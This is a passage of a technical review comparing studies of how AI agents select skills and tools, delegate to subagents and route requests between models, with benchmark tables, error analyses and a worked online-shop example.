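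Length alone therefore can't explain the failure. Liu and colleagues conclude that the irrelevant descriptions interfere because each one acts as a conditional instruction (open this skill if such a situation arises) that the agent has to track during the task. The results fit that account, but masking also left the needed skills as the only entries with a readable description, which would make them easy to spot whatever caused the original failure. The researchers also didn't look inside the models, so it's unclear whether the right description still drew the most attention, as Chen found with short lists.

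They also told the agents to plan which skills to use before starting work. The standard prompt already required agents to check for a matching skill before running any commands, but with the added instruction, runs that opened no skills fell from 62.2% to 15.7%, and the share of needed skills opened rose from 18.6% to 44.6%. The plans named only 39.9% of the needed skills, compared with 70.6% when the models only had to choose skills. Agents also failed to carry out some plans. In a task on adaptive cruise control, GLM-5 wrote that it would open three skills, opened one, and failed the task.

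### What preselection gains and costs

Preselection recovered most of the loss. These are the results with 1,000 irrelevant skills on the full set of tasks:

| Preselector | Needed skills passed on | Needed skills opened | Tasks solved | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | all | 27.4% | 38.6% | 1,966,000 |
| Language model | 73.9% | 62.0% | 51.6% | 547,000 |
| Embedding similarity | 74.1% | 58.6% | 46.5% | 503,000 |
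| Hybrid | 81.9% | 67.1% | 52.8% | 554,000 |

The two methods that use a language model brought task success back to about where it was without any irrelevant skills. The hybrid beat the language model alone by three of the 246 combinations of task and model, too few to tell which is better. With 10,000 irrelevant skills, Liu and colleagues judged it infeasible for a model to read the full list. At that size, models still solved 50.4% of tasks with the hybrid, against 41.5% with embedding similarity. The hybrid writes several queries because a search based on the whole request can concentrate on one part of the task and miss the others.

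Preselection also cut token use by nearly three quarters, because an agent given the whole library processes it again at every step. But it delayed the agent's start by a median of 19 seconds with the language model and 41 seconds with the hybrid, although the two ran at different times and under different server loads. Such a delay is minor for tasks that took 17 minutes on average, but a customer waiting for a chat reply would notice it.

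A more serious drawback is that the agent cannot recover a skill the preselector has left out. The tasks needed 2.5 skills on average, and with 1,000 irrelevant skills in the library, the three preselectors passed on between 1.8 and 2.0 of them. On the ten tasks used for the masking test, agents with a language-model preselector opened 50.4% of the needed skills, not much more than the 44.6% opened by agents reminded to plan. For a library of moderate size, a reminder may be worth trying first, since it requires almost nothing extra.

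### Missed skills and confused skills

In *SKILL-USE*, Han, Xu and colleagues (2026) also found that most failures were runs in which the agent opened no skill, though their libraries were much smaller. They installed one relevant skill alone or with 9, 19 or 29 others drawn at random, and ran the agents in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding harness. Agents opened the right skill noticeably less often with ten skills installed than with one, especially when they ran on weaker models, and adding more changed little. Wrong choices stayed below a few percent and mainly involved skills with broad descriptions, such as `software-architecture`.

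Two other studies found that models confuse similar skills. In *SkillCoach*, Zhu, Mao and colleagues (2026) gave agents the right skills for each task plus five others, two that were unrelated and three that looked relevant but did not apply. They scored each agent's selection with a version of F1. The extra skills lowered the score for all seven models. It fell from 100 to 96 for GPT-5.5, from 98 to 78 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 92 to 44 for the small Qwen3.5-9B.

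*SKILL++* (2026) reports a more severe decline. Its test uses 198 programming requests that each need three to five skills, in a library that grows from 27 skills to 731. Almost all the added skills had to pass three filters. Their descriptions had to resemble that of a needed skill, a language model had to rank them highly for a request meant for that skill, and another model had to confirm that they couldn't replace it. For example, the library soon included `math-tools`, `math-help` and `discover-math` alongside the guide to Python's `math` module. Claude Haiku 4.5 picked five skills for each request. It picked every needed skill for 92.5% of requests at the first checkpoint (87 skills), but for only 36.4% with the full library. It missed 200 needed skills in the full library, picking a similar skill instead in 46% of cases and a general-purpose or redundant one in another 41.5%.

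The apparent conflict between these results comes largely from how the researchers built their tests.

| Study | Added skills | Task for the model | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Up to 1,000, random | Do the work, opening skills if useful | Opens too few skills, or none |
| Han and colleagues | Up to 29, random | The same | Opens none |
| Zhu and colleagues | Five, of which three similar | The same | Selection gets less accurate |
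| *SKILL++* | About 700, nearly all similar | Name five skills | Similar and general skills displace needed ones |

Adding similar skills makes it much harder for models to find the right ones than adding random skills does. When *SKILL++* added 679 random skills, Haiku found every needed skill for 84.3% of requests, compared with 36.4% when the added skills were similar. Zhu and colleagues made the same comparison with 50 added skills, in a test where the models only had to choose. GPT-5.5 scored 0.84 with random skills and 0.59 with very similar ones, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.87 and 0.71. Random skills seldom look like plausible replacements for the right one, so the tests by Liu and Han and their colleagues gave agents few chances to substitute a wrong skill.

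The task also determines which errors a test can record. Haiku had to choose five skills every time, so whenever it missed a needed skill, it chose another one instead. It could not make the most common error among agents carrying out tasks, which was to choose no skill at all.

Both findings therefore hold, but for different kinds of library. An agent with hundreds of installed skills on unrelated subjects is likely to ignore the useful ones during a task. If a company's departments have each written their own refund procedure, the agent is likely to pick the wrong department's version. Both errors are likely in a large public market, which contains unrelated skills as well as near-copies.

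The harness also affects how often agents open skills. In Han and colleagues' main test, which had 177 tasks, DeepSeek-V4-Pro opened the relevant skill in 32% of runs in Claude Code and 65% in Codex, OpenAI's coding harness. GPT-5.5 opened it in 97% of runs in both. A model's omission rate is therefore not very informative unless the harness is also reported.

Models that seldom miss a relevant skill may also open skills they don't need. Han and colleagues wrote 53 further tasks that shared a skill's subject but didn't need its procedure, so opening the skill was over-dispatch. The six models they tested disagreed on nine of these tasks. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which had opened the relevant skill in about 97% of runs in Claude Code, each opened the unneeded skill in seven of the nine. GLM-5.1, which had opened the relevant skill in only 32%, opened the unneeded one in two. Ross and colleagues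 found a similar trade-off when they trained models to make fewer unnecessary tool calls.

### What descriptions leave out

In all these tests, the model sees only names and descriptions. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SkillRouter*, examined how much that omits in a collection of about 78,000 skills. The median description was 21 words long, while the median body, which contains the full instructions, was 704. Two skills can have nearly interchangeable descriptions but different bodies. In one of their examples, a task needs a skill that transcribes audio on the user's own computer and returns timestamps, while a competing skill sends the audio to a cloud service.

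They took 75 SkillsBench tasks, searched the whole collection for each one, and checked whether the top result was a skill the task needed. Their strongest untrained system used an embedding model to find candidates and a second model, a reranker, to compare each candidate with the request. Its top result was correct for 68% of tasks when it could read the skills' bodies, and for 24% when it could read only their names and descriptions. The accuracy of two simpler systems fell by 37 and 39 percentage points without the bodies.

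Better descriptions recovered part of the loss. Zheng and colleagues had a language model rewrite each needed skill's description from its body, without seeing the request. The strongest untrained system then scored 61%. That figure is probably too optimistic for a real library, because the competing skills kept their old descriptions. The researchers also trained two embedding models on the same examples, one with the bodies and one without. The model with the bodies scored 65% and the other 51%, so training did not make up for the missing text.

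These results come from search models of up to 8 billion parameters each, in a collection with many overlapping skills, and a large language model might infer more from a short description. Still, they suggest that explicit routing has an advantage, because a preselector can index every skill's body in advance, whereas an agent that chooses from the prompt cannot read a body until it has opened the skill. Liu and colleagues' preselectors did not have this advantage because they used only names and descriptions.

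Zheng and colleagues also trained a pair of small models that read the bodies and have 1.2 billion parameters in total. The pair ranked a needed skill first 74% of the time and took about half a second per request. Four coding agents solved 14.9% of the tasks without skills, 32.7% with the right skills, and 27.6% with only the skill that the pair ranked first. They solved 25.8% with the best untrained system. The researchers did not test whether the difference between the trained and untrained systems was statistically significant.

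A description that matches a skill's body may still fail to distinguish it from similar skills. In the *SKILL++* test, rewriting each new skill's description from its body alone raised the share of requests that got every skill they needed from 36.4% to 44.4%. The SKILL++ method raised it to 76.3%. For each new skill, a language model compares it with the most similar existing skill, writes a description that starts with the difference, and adds a short list of related work the skill does not cover. If the new skill's name resembles an existing one, the model makes it more specific. The shop could do the same by hand, for instance by adding "does not cover duplicate card charges" to the description of its refund skill.

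The gain was smaller for stronger models, at about 12 points for GPT-5.6 Sol compared with 40 for Haiku. Descriptions can also overstate what a tool or skill does, either by accident or because someone wrote them to attract calls. *SKILL++* checked 85 of the added skills that Haiku had selected and found that the descriptions of 18 claimed something their bodies did not support.

### Whether showing everything makes selection meaningless

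Repantis, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *The 99% Success Paradox*, make a mathematical argument against showing an agent all its tools. They compare how often a search system succeeds with how often a random draw would, and express the ratio in bits:

selectivity = log₂(*P*_observed / *P*_random)

A result of 0 means the system succeeds no more often than chance, and each extra bit doubles its success rate relative to a random list. The system succeeds if the list it shows the model contains at least one suitable item. If a library has *N* tools, *R* of them suit the task, and the system shows the model *K* tools, a random list contains *KR/N* suitable tools on average. Once that number reaches about 3, a random list succeeds roughly 95% of the time, so even a perfect system can do only slightly better.

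Repantis and colleagues give the example of an agent with 58 tools, four of which suit the task. If the system shows five tools, a random list would include a suitable one 31% of the time, so a perfect system can reach at most 1.7 bits. With 20 tools the maximum is about 0.3 bits, and with all 58 it is zero. They conclude that this falling maximum is why agents struggle to select tools, but they only calculated the example and did not test it on agents.

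The calculation is correct, but it scores only the list the model receives, not the model's choice from that list. If the harness shows every tool, a random list of the same length contains the same tools, so the score is zero for any library. But an agent that sees all 58 tools and calls one of the four suitable ones still provides 3.9 bits of selection, since a random pick would be suitable only 7% of the time.

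The argument cannot explain the failures that Liu and colleagues found. When an agent sees the whole library, *K* equals *N*, so *KR/N* is the number of needed skills, about 2.5 in their tasks. Increasing the number of irrelevant skills from zero to 1,000 did not change *KR/N*, but the share of needed skills that the agent opened fell from 73.6% to 27.4%. Masking the irrelevant entries did not change *KR/N* either, but it raised that share from 18.6% to 63.9% on the ten tasks.

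Repantis and colleagues also give a version of the formula for recall, which can be applied to the choice of skills itself. Models that saw the full library of roughly 1,000 skills and named up to five found 73.9% of the needed ones, compared with about 0.5% expected by chance. That is a selectivity of at least 7.2 bits, so models that see every skill can choose very selectively. Agents carrying out tasks opened only 0.66 skills per run on average and found 27.4% of the needed ones, compared with less than 0.1% expected by chance, which gives about 8.7 bits. The agents score higher even though they missed most of the skills they needed, because opening fewer skills lowers the recall expected by chance. The formula is therefore a poor measure of dispatch wherever omission is the main error.

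The advice to show fewer tools is still consistent with the preselection results. Repantis and colleagues also found some direct evidence that longer lists hurt performance, although they tested documents rather than tools and used only 50 questions per condition. When they gave a language model 100 retrieved documents instead of 10, its accuracy on a classification task fell from 66% to 50% with one search method and from 68% to 58% with another.

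### Searching on demand

A third design gives the agent a search tool instead of a list. The agent starts with few or no descriptions in its prompt, searches the library when it needs something, and loads what it finds. Unlike an agent limited to tools chosen in advance, it can search again if the task turns out to need another tool.

In Anthropic's 2025 guidance on tool use, which Repantis and colleagues cite, the definitions of 58 tools took up about 55,000 tokens before the agent had read a request, and some larger setups exceeded 134,000. The same guidance lists choosing the wrong tool and passing the wrong arguments as the most common failures, especially when tools have similar names. Searching for tools shortens the prompt, but the model can still confuse similarly named tools in the search results.

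Zhu and colleagues tested something close to this design with skills. Their models could list, search and read the skills in a library before naming the ones that applied, and did not have to carry out the task. As the library grew, selection scores fell by at least 0.10 and did not recover. This happened at about 45 added skills for Gemini 3.1 Pro, about 55 for GPT-5.5 and about 195 for Claude Opus 4.7. With 50,000 added skills, GPT-5.5 found none of the needed skills in 60% of cases and Opus in 40%. The published failure rates are all multiples of ten percentage points, which suggests there were few cases, so these thresholds are approximate.

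Those models also had an advantage over a working agent because choosing skills was their whole task. An agent that searches on demand must first identify the need for a skill while doing other work. In that situation, Liu and colleagues' agents often did not open any skills.

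## Delegating to subagents

Subagents appear in an orchestrator's prompt much as tools do, as names and descriptions. To delegate, the orchestrator decides whether to hand over any of the work, which subagent gets it, and what to write in the brief. A subagent usually starts with an empty context, so it has only its standing instructions and the brief to work from.

The first decision can fail by omission or over-dispatch, such as when the shop's agent calls in billing for a customer who only wants to know whether an order has shipped. The second can fail by substitution. If the shop adds a returns subagent, the agent might send it a complaint about a double charge. Even if the agent correctly chooses billing, it might write "Reverse the duplicate charge on order 5512" in the brief, although nobody has checked that there is a duplicate. This error resembles a wrong argument in a tool call,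 but a schema can't catch it because the brief is free text.

Some subagents have access that the orchestrator lacks, such as a billing subagent with access to the card records. Otherwise, developers mostly use subagents to save time, since several can work at once, or to keep long documents and failed attempts out of the orchestrator's context. In *The Orchestrator's Tax*, Garg (2026) argues from one incident that the real benefit is protecting the context, not speed.

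### Delegating too much or too little

*MS-Eval* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well orchestrators judge when to delegate. It used 166 office tasks, such as managing online courses, querying company data and surveying research papers. Each task had a written delegation plan that set out when to launch subagents, which types to use and which part of the work each one should do. According to these plans, 89 tasks needed subagents and 77 did not. The orchestrator also had the ordinary tools, so it could always do the work itself.

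Two rates describe the decision whether to delegate:

under-delegation rate = tasks that needed subagents but got none ÷ all tasks that needed them

over-delegation rate = tasks that needed no subagents but got some ÷ all tasks that needed none

GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, called subagents on 72 of the 77 tasks that needed none, an over-delegation rate of 93.5%. MiniMax-M3 instead failed to delegate on 79.7% of the tasks that needed a subagent.

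The hit scores compare the parts of the work the orchestrator delegated with the parts the plan assigns to subagents. A language model labels each subagent's job by its function, such as searching for papers or writing a spreadsheet, and subagents that work on the same part count as one unit. Each delegated unit can match at most one planned unit. Ding and colleagues calculate precision, recall and F1 the same way as for tool choice, using the planned units as the gold labels.

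A run can match the planned delegation closely and still take nearly twice as many steps as a single agent. In the plan for one literature review, five subagents search for papers on five topics, and the orchestrator then writes the document. DeepSeek-V4-Flash launched the five searches and then a sixth subagent to write the document. If each topic counts as a unit, precision is 5/6 (83%), recall is 5/5 (100%) and F1 is 91%. But the full run took 97 steps, compared with 51 for a single agent doing the whole task, and the sixth subagent alone took 70. These totals count only the slowest subagent when several run at once.

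These are the results for all eight models, each with the same set of specialised subagents. The last column compares each model with itself working alone.

| Model | Under-delegation | Over-delegation | Hit F1 | Change in success rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 93.5% | 41.0% | −21.7 |
| GLM-5.3 | 8.9% | 64.9% | 51.1% | +4.2 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 15.7% | 59.7% | 47.6% | +10.2 |
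| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 16.8% | 57.1% | 47.4% | 0.0 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 26.9% | 50.6% | 37.0% | +1.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39.3% | 29.8% | 31.4% | −4.2 |
| Kimi-K3 | 50.5% | 16.8% | 34.1% | +10.2 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 79.7% | 9.0% | 15.5% | +3.6 |

Over-delegation falls at every step down the table as under-delegation rises, so the models differ mainly in how readily they delegate, and much less in how well they distinguish tasks that need delegation from tasks that don't. GPT-5.6 Sol delegated on 92% of the tasks that needed it and 94% of those that didn't, so its low under-delegation rate isn't evidence of good judgement. Kimi-K3 distinguished them best, delegating on 50% and 17% respectively, a difference of 33 points. The difference was between 22 and 31 points for most of the other models, and 11 for MiniMax-M3.

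The rates also depend on the set-up. All the models ran in Kimi Code, a harness from the company that makes the Kimi models, with instructions that included examples of delegation. GPT-5.6 Sol ran at medium reasoning effort, while Kimi-K3 and both GLM models ran at maximum. GPT-5.6 Sol might delegate much less in another harness. In Han and colleagues' test of skills, changing only the harness doubled how often DeepSeek opened a skill.

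### Whether the tasks needed subagents

To find out what good delegation is worth, Ding and colleagues gave DeepSeek-V4-Flash the plans themselves and told it to follow them. It did so almost perfectly, with an under-delegation rate of 2.2%, an over-delegation rate of 1.3% and an F1 of 92.5%. They then compared these runs with a single agent, using scores in which 50% means that the two did equally well. The score for cost is

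single agent's cost ÷ (single agent's cost + cost with subagents) = 23.6%

so the subagents made the work 0.764/0.236, or about 3.2, times as expensive. By the same arithmetic, the runs took about 13% fewer steps (a score of 53.5%), and their success rate was 98% of the single agent's (49.6%). With near-perfect delegation, then, the system was faster but much dearer, and it solved no more tasks.

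This casts doubt on the gold labels. The annotators designed their plans to run as much as possible in parallel and to keep exploratory work out of the orchestrator's context. They did not test whether a single agent would fail without subagents, so "needed" seems to mean that subagents could finish the task sooner. MiniMax-M3 could still do the work itself when it skipped its subagents, so much of its 79.7% may reflect lost time rather than omission in the strict sense. However, the test with supplied plans used only one model and only general-purpose subagents, so a stronger model might have got more out of the same plans.

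Qwen3.8-Max provides the best evidence that delegation can also help a model solve tasks it would otherwise fail. With subagents available, it solved 20 tasks that it had failed alone and failed three that it had solved alone. Ding and colleagues attribute 14 of the 20 to delegation, and in seven of those 14, subagents checked the work and fixed errors. Kimi-K3 gained just as much overall, but in half of the 26 tasks it newly solved, it never called a subagent. MiniMax-M3 also newly solved 26 tasks, 24 of them without calling a subagent, and it failed 14 that it had solved alone, again without delegating. Ding and colleagues suggest that the instructions about delegation sometimes lead the orchestrator to a better solution of its own. Chance is at least as likely an explanation for many of these changes, since the comparison uses only one run with subagents and one without. Either way, small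 differences in the last column of the table, such as GLM-5.3's 4.2 points, are weak evidence about the effect of delegation.

GPT-5.6 Sol's loss is too large to dismiss in this way. With subagents, it failed 45 tasks that it had solved alone and solved only nine that it had failed alone. Ding and colleagues traced 33 of the 45 failures to a subagent's failure or to unchecked output. The same cause accounts for over half of the 124 such failures across all eight models. In one case, a data-analysis subagent worked for a few steps and returned a summary that left out necessary details. The subagents that wrote the spreadsheet and the emails relied on that summary, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed after 41 steps on a task that it had solved alone in 21.

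Whether subagents ran in parallel or in sequence also affected the number of steps. One task required the orchestrator to collect enrolment data from several courses and produce a slide deck and two spreadsheets. GLM-5.3 ran its subagents in parallel and finished in 23 steps, compared with 36 when it worked alone. GPT-5.6 Sol called four subagents one after another and took 63 steps, compared with 25 alone.

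### Choosing the subagent

Developers can offer an orchestrator a few general subagents or a larger number of specialists. Ding and colleagues compared the two with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The general set had an explorer that could only read and a coder that could also edit. The specialised set replaced them with six subagents, including an academic literature researcher, a financial market analyst and an office report builder. Both sets also had a planner, which is not counted in the delegation rates.

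With specialists available, under-delegation fell from 52.8% to 16.8%, but over-delegation rose from 9.0% to 57.1%. The model delegated more often both when it should have and when it shouldn't have, and it distinguished the two kinds of task less well, as the gap between their delegation rates fell from 38 points to 26. In a third version, which used the general set but forced the model to consult the planner before doing anything else, over-delegation was even higher, at 61.0%.

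Ding and colleagues nevertheless recommend specialists, because they scored best on a combined index (20.8%, against 11.6% for the general set). The index multiplies the hit F1 by the average of the success, speed and cost scores. That average was almost the same for both sets (43.8% and 42.9%), so nearly all of the advantage comes from F1, which measures agreement with the annotators' plans. Agreeing with those plans more often is a weak reason to prefer specialists if following them perfectly doesn't raise the success rate.

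The hit scores are also a poor measure of how often work goes to an unsuitable subagent. They match jobs by function, regardless of which subagent does them, so an orchestrator that gives a literature search to the financial analyst can still score a hit. Matching by function does make it possible to compare different sets of subagents.

*SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring that choice. Its orchestrator creates the subagents. For each one, it writes a role and a brief, grants tools, and picks a language model from a fixed pool, using a short description of each model. The test has eight types of task with 50 examples each, from solving hard mathematics problems to finding the cause of a software failure. The orchestrator is not allowed to use tools or answer by itself, so the test cannot show whether it should have delegated at all.

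GPT-5.4 scored highest as an orchestrator, averaging 50.5 out of 100, ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.6 with 43.5 and Kimi K2.5 with 32.8. Gao and colleagues also had a language model rate how well each orchestrator split up the task, delegated the parts and combined the results. Combining the results was rated lowest overall, but delegation was the weakest step on three types of task that call for subagents with different roles, such as reviewing a scientific paper from several perspectives.

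They then gave GPT-5.4 notes drawn from earlier runs, which raised its scores on all four types of task. The notes contained general workflows, practical tips and a profile of how well each model in the pool had done on similar tasks. Leaving out the profiles lowered scores by 2.5 points on average, compared with 1.2 for the workflows and 1.8 for the tips. With 50 examples per task these differences are small, but they suggest that the original descriptions, which were based on public information about the models, lacked something an orchestrator needs. A description of a subagent's model would ideally also cover security, because a weaker model may be easier to manipulate when it reads untrusted material.

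For subagents that developers define in advance, Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* (2026) recommends descriptions that state when to use the subagent, not just what it is. For example, "Reviews code for security issues before commits" works better than "security expert". The guide also warns that too many specialist subagents make automatic delegation less reliable, and says most teams settle on a handful.

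### Errors in the brief

An orchestrator can choose the right subagent and still give it the wrong task. In *Lost in Delegation*, Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues (2026) found many such errors on simple factual questions. They tested four models from 2025 (Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-30B) with prompts that each asked for up to five independent facts, such as the publication years of books, the ages of Nobel laureates or the growth rates of several economies.

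In the single-agent version, the model searched the web itself. With forced delegation, an orchestrator without web access passed each question to a subagent that could search. The subagent ran on the same model and returned only its final answer. With optional delegation, the orchestrator could either delegate or answer from memory. The questions covered facts from before and after the models' knowledge cutoffs, the dates their training data end.

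| Set-up | Accuracy before the cutoff | Accuracy after the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| No web access | 0.53 | 0.01 |
| Single agent | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Optional delegation | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Forced delegation | 0.77 | 0.66 |

On average, delegation made little or no difference on older facts but lowered scores by about ten points on newer ones. A lack of searching can't explain the drop, because the subagents together could make twice as many searches as the single agent. The effect varied widely between models. On economic growth after the cutoff, GPT-5 scored 0.89 alone and 0.35 with forced delegation, while Qwen did better with forced delegation than alone in six of its eight tests. Some of these tests were small, with as few as 12 prompts.

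Some errors occurred because orchestrators added details to the brief that the user had not given. *The Calamity Club* is a novel from 2026, so GPT-5 could not know it from its training data. Asked for its release year, GPT-5 told the subagent to find the most notable film or short film with that title. The novel appeared three times in the subagent's search results, but the subagent was looking for a film and eventually guessed 1913, which the orchestrator gave as its answer. In another case, GPT-5's brief described a new novel called *The Night We Met* as a song. The subagent correctly returned the year of the song with that title, 2015.

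There was only one kind of subagent, so choosing a different one could not have prevented these errors. When GPT-5 was forced to delegate and specified what kind of work a title was, it was right 93% of the time for older books and only 6% for new ones. Single agents also made false assumptions in their search queries, but they added details less often. They could see the original request alongside the search results, whereas a subagent has only the brief.

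Details that an orchestrator adds to a request can help the subagent when they are correct, so banning them would not be a good solution. For a book called *Sebring*, the orchestrator added the author's name, which helped the subagent find the right work. An orchestrator could instead pass on the user's exact words and mark its own additions as guesses, though Stojanovska and colleagues did not test this.

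Subagents also left out information when they reported back. When a website refused access, a single agent saw the error and could try another source. A subagent often returned an answer without mentioning the refusal, so the orchestrator could send the next subagent to the same site. On items where a site had refused access, single agents were right 73% of the time, compared with 54% for forced delegation. Refusals were also more common with delegation, so part of this gap may come from differences in which items were affected.

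Having subagents report their failures helps only if the orchestrator uses the reports well. Stojanovska and colleagues told subagents to report every page they couldn't open. On economic growth after the cutoff, this raised GPT-5's accuracy with forced delegation from 0.35 to 0.44, still far below the 0.89 it reached alone, but lowered gpt-oss-120b's from 0.73 to 0.64.

Orchestrators sometimes failed to accept correct answers as well. One rejected a subagent's correct publication date for a novel, 2016, because it had the date as 2022. Such rejections were rare, at 0.3% or less. More often, orchestrators delegated the same question again, doing so after 6.4% of correct answers on older facts and 8.8% on newer ones. Most of these repeats were probably over-dispatch, although an orchestrator that cannot search has few other ways to check an answer.

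### Handoffs between departments

Factual questions are easy to split up because the answers don't depend on one another. *Beyond the All-in-One Agent* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on tasks whose parts do depend on one another. Its benchmark, EntCollabBench, simulates a company with 11 agents in six departments, including IT, human resources, engineering and an approval centre. Each agent can use only the systems its role permits, and each of the 300 tasks involves at least two departments. The instructions describe a business goal without naming the agents to involve, so the starting agent has to work out which agent is responsible for what.

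Yu and colleagues describe three recurring faults in delegation:

- *Missing delegation.* An agent does its own part and never contacts the next department.
- *Underspecified delegation.* The right agent gets a request without the text, file or code branch that it needs to act on.
- *Mistimed delegation.* An agent hands over work before the prerequisites are ready, for instance by asking a tester to check code that the developer has not yet submitted.

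In the second and third cases, the recipient may be unable to succeed however capable it is. For example, the agent that maintains the company's help articles had the lowest pass rate of any operational role, but it did considerably better when it started the task than when it received work from other agents. When it came later in the chain, it often failed because an earlier agent had not delegated the work or had passed on incomplete content or wrong information.

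The best model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, completed 62.0% of the tasks, ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.6 with 52.7% and GPT-5.4 with 42.3%. Strong models often passed more than 80% of the checks on individual agents. Yu and colleagues take this difference as a sign that the main difficulty lies in routing, passing on context and coordination. But part of the gap arises because a task counts as complete only if every agent involved passes. If three agents each pass independently 80% of the time, all three pass only 51% of the time, even with perfect handoffs.

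Some failures had nothing to do with delegation. For example, an agent that was supposed to update an existing incident report might search for it with the wrong identifier, fail to find it and create a new report. The right agent had the job but substituted one tool for another.

### One agent or several

The case for using several agents is strongest when a task involves more material than one agent can handle well. In a 2025 report quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, Anthropic said that a research system with Claude Opus 4 as orchestrator and Claude Sonnet 4 subagents outperformed Opus 4 alone by 90.2% on an internal test. The advantage was greatest on questions that required several independent searches at once. Multi-agent systems used about 15 times as many tokens as ordinary chats.

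SwarmBench has a similar result. On questions about document collections averaging more than 200,000 tokens, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 16.1 alone and 40.4 as an orchestrator. Delegation may not account for the whole gain, because the orchestrator could also assign work to other models. By contrast, the prompts in *Lost in Delegation* required at most five facts, which a single agent could look up without filling its context. Using subagents therefore had little benefit, and information could be lost at every handoff.

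Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) is more cautious than the company's 2025 result. It advises developers to start with the simplest arrangement that could work and add to it only where it performs poorly. It also suggests dividing work by the context each part needs, not by type. If two subagents need the same information, everything one discovers must go through the orchestrator to reach the other, and important details often get lost after several such handoffs.

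The guide to subagents in Claude Code lists cases in which Anthropic recommends keeping the work in one agent:

- Each step needs the full output of the steps before it.
- Two subagents would have to edit the same file.
- The task is so small that delegation costs more than it saves.

The guide recommends a different arrangement when agents need to talk to one another, because subagents can report only to the orchestrator. According to the guide, delegation is worthwhile when a task has three or more independent parts, requires reading ten or more files, or needs a reviewer who has not seen the earlier discussion.

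This guidance comes from a company that sells the product and includes no measurements, but it fits most of the test results. The lossy summary that spoiled GPT-5.6 Sol's spreadsheet was part of a chain of dependent steps, which is the first case on the list. The shop could use the same criteria to decide which subagents to keep. A separate refund subagent would need the order details and the customer's complaint, both of which the main agent already has, so the shop should probably fold it into the main agent. The shop has a better reason to keep billing separate if it doesn't want the agent that talks to customers to have access to everyone's card records. The main agent then has to pass on the customer's account, the order number and the complaint in the customer's own words, and ask billing to find out what happened before anyone reverses a charge.

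## Separate routers that choose a model or adapter

A trained router only dispatches requests, while an orchestrator also does other work. The router is usually a small classifier that runs before any large model receives the request, and it chooses between whole models. Developers use routers mainly to save money, because a cheap model can answer many requests as well as an expensive one. In the shop, a router would decide which language model handles the message "I was charged twice". That model would then choose the tool or subagent, so a poor choice of model makes a wrong choice of tool more likely.

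### How a trained router decides

Agarwal and colleagues built Switchcraft, a router for tool-calling agents, by training DistilBERT, a small language model with 67 million parameters. It predicts which of the eight models would answer a query correctly, based on the query's text and its list of tools. A further step converts the classifier's raw score for each model into a probability. The researchers fit this conversion on separate queries, so that a model with a predicted probability of 0.9 should succeed about nine times in ten.

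Let *p_m* be the predicted probability that model *m* answers correctly, *c_m* its average cost per query, and *p_∅* the probability that every model fails. The router then applies this rule:

- if *p_∅* ≥ *τ_a*, abstain
- otherwise, choose the model with the lowest *c_m* among those with *p_m* ≥ *τ_r*
- if no model has *p_m* ≥ *τ_r*, choose the one with the highest *p_m*

The standard version sets the abstention threshold (*τ_a*) at 0.75 and the reliability threshold (*τ_r*) at 0.90. A second small model estimates *p_∅* from the eight probabilities. Multiplying the eight chances of failure would underestimate it, because models tend to fail on the same queries.

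Suppose the shop's router can choose among three models. The costs are averages from Agarwal and colleagues' test, and the probabilities are invented.

| Model | Probability of a correct answer | Cost per 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 0.81 | $0.29 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.92 | $1.28 |
| GPT-5.3-chat | 0.95 | $6.62 |

Suppose *p_∅* is 0.03 for "I was charged twice". That is below the abstention threshold of 0.75, so the router doesn't abstain. Two models meet the reliability threshold of 0.90, and the router sends the request to the cheaper one, GPT-5-mini. With a reliability threshold of 0.80, it would choose GPT-5-nano, and with 0.94, GPT-5.3-chat. If the customer had written only "do it again", *p_∅* might be 0.80. The router would then return the request to the agent, which could ask the customer what they meant or try the most expensive model anyway.

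The rule uses measured costs because list prices don't account for how many tokens a model uses per query. Qwen-3.5-9B has the lowest list price of the eight models, but it costs 23% more per query than GPT-5-nano because it uses more tokens.

The models Switchcraft chose answered 78.3% of test queries correctly. The best single model, GPT-5.3-chat, answered 75.6% correctly, and Switchcraft cost 59% less than using it. A perfect router would have reached 85.7%. A simple rule based on the number of conversation turns reached 76.1% but cost three times as much as Switchcraft.

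### Where Switchcraft goes wrong

Switchcraft misrouted 1,325 of the 9,746 test queries, or 13.6%. No model could answer 1,393 of the queries, and at least one model could answer each of the other 8,353.

| Error | Queries | Rate where the error was possible |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong model, although another would have succeeded | 640 | 7.7% of 8,353 |
| False abstention, although some model would have succeeded | 85 | 1.0% of 8,353 |
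| Missed abstention, when every model would fail | 600 | 43.1% of 1,393 |

Agarwal and colleagues count missed abstentions as wasted money, since no choice of model could have produced a correct answer. That holds for their test, which didn't run most of the calls. In a live agent, the harness may carry out the incorrect call, so a missed abstention could also lead to, for example, a refund going to the wrong customer. A false abstention does less damage if the agent then uses a strong model.

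Switchcraft failed to get a correct answer on 12.6% of the 5,734 queries where the choice of model mattered, compared with 17.1% for GPT-5.3-chat alone and 32.0% for a random choice. Its misrouting rate depended heavily on how many of the eight models could succeed. The rate was 62.7% when only one could and 0.1% when all could.

Sending more queries to expensive models would not prevent all of these errors. In 21% of the wrong-model cases, Switchcraft chose GPT-5.3-chat or GPT-5.4, the two most expensive models, when a different model would have succeeded.

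Misrouting also rose with the number of tools in the query, from 11.9% with one tool to 13.5% with four to six and 16.3% with 11 to 50. Agarwal and colleagues suggest the router's short input window as a cause. DistilBERT accepts only 512 tokens, and Switchcraft limits the list of tools to 100 tokens by keeping only function and argument names, without descriptions. When some tools are left out of the input, the router has less information about how hard the request is.

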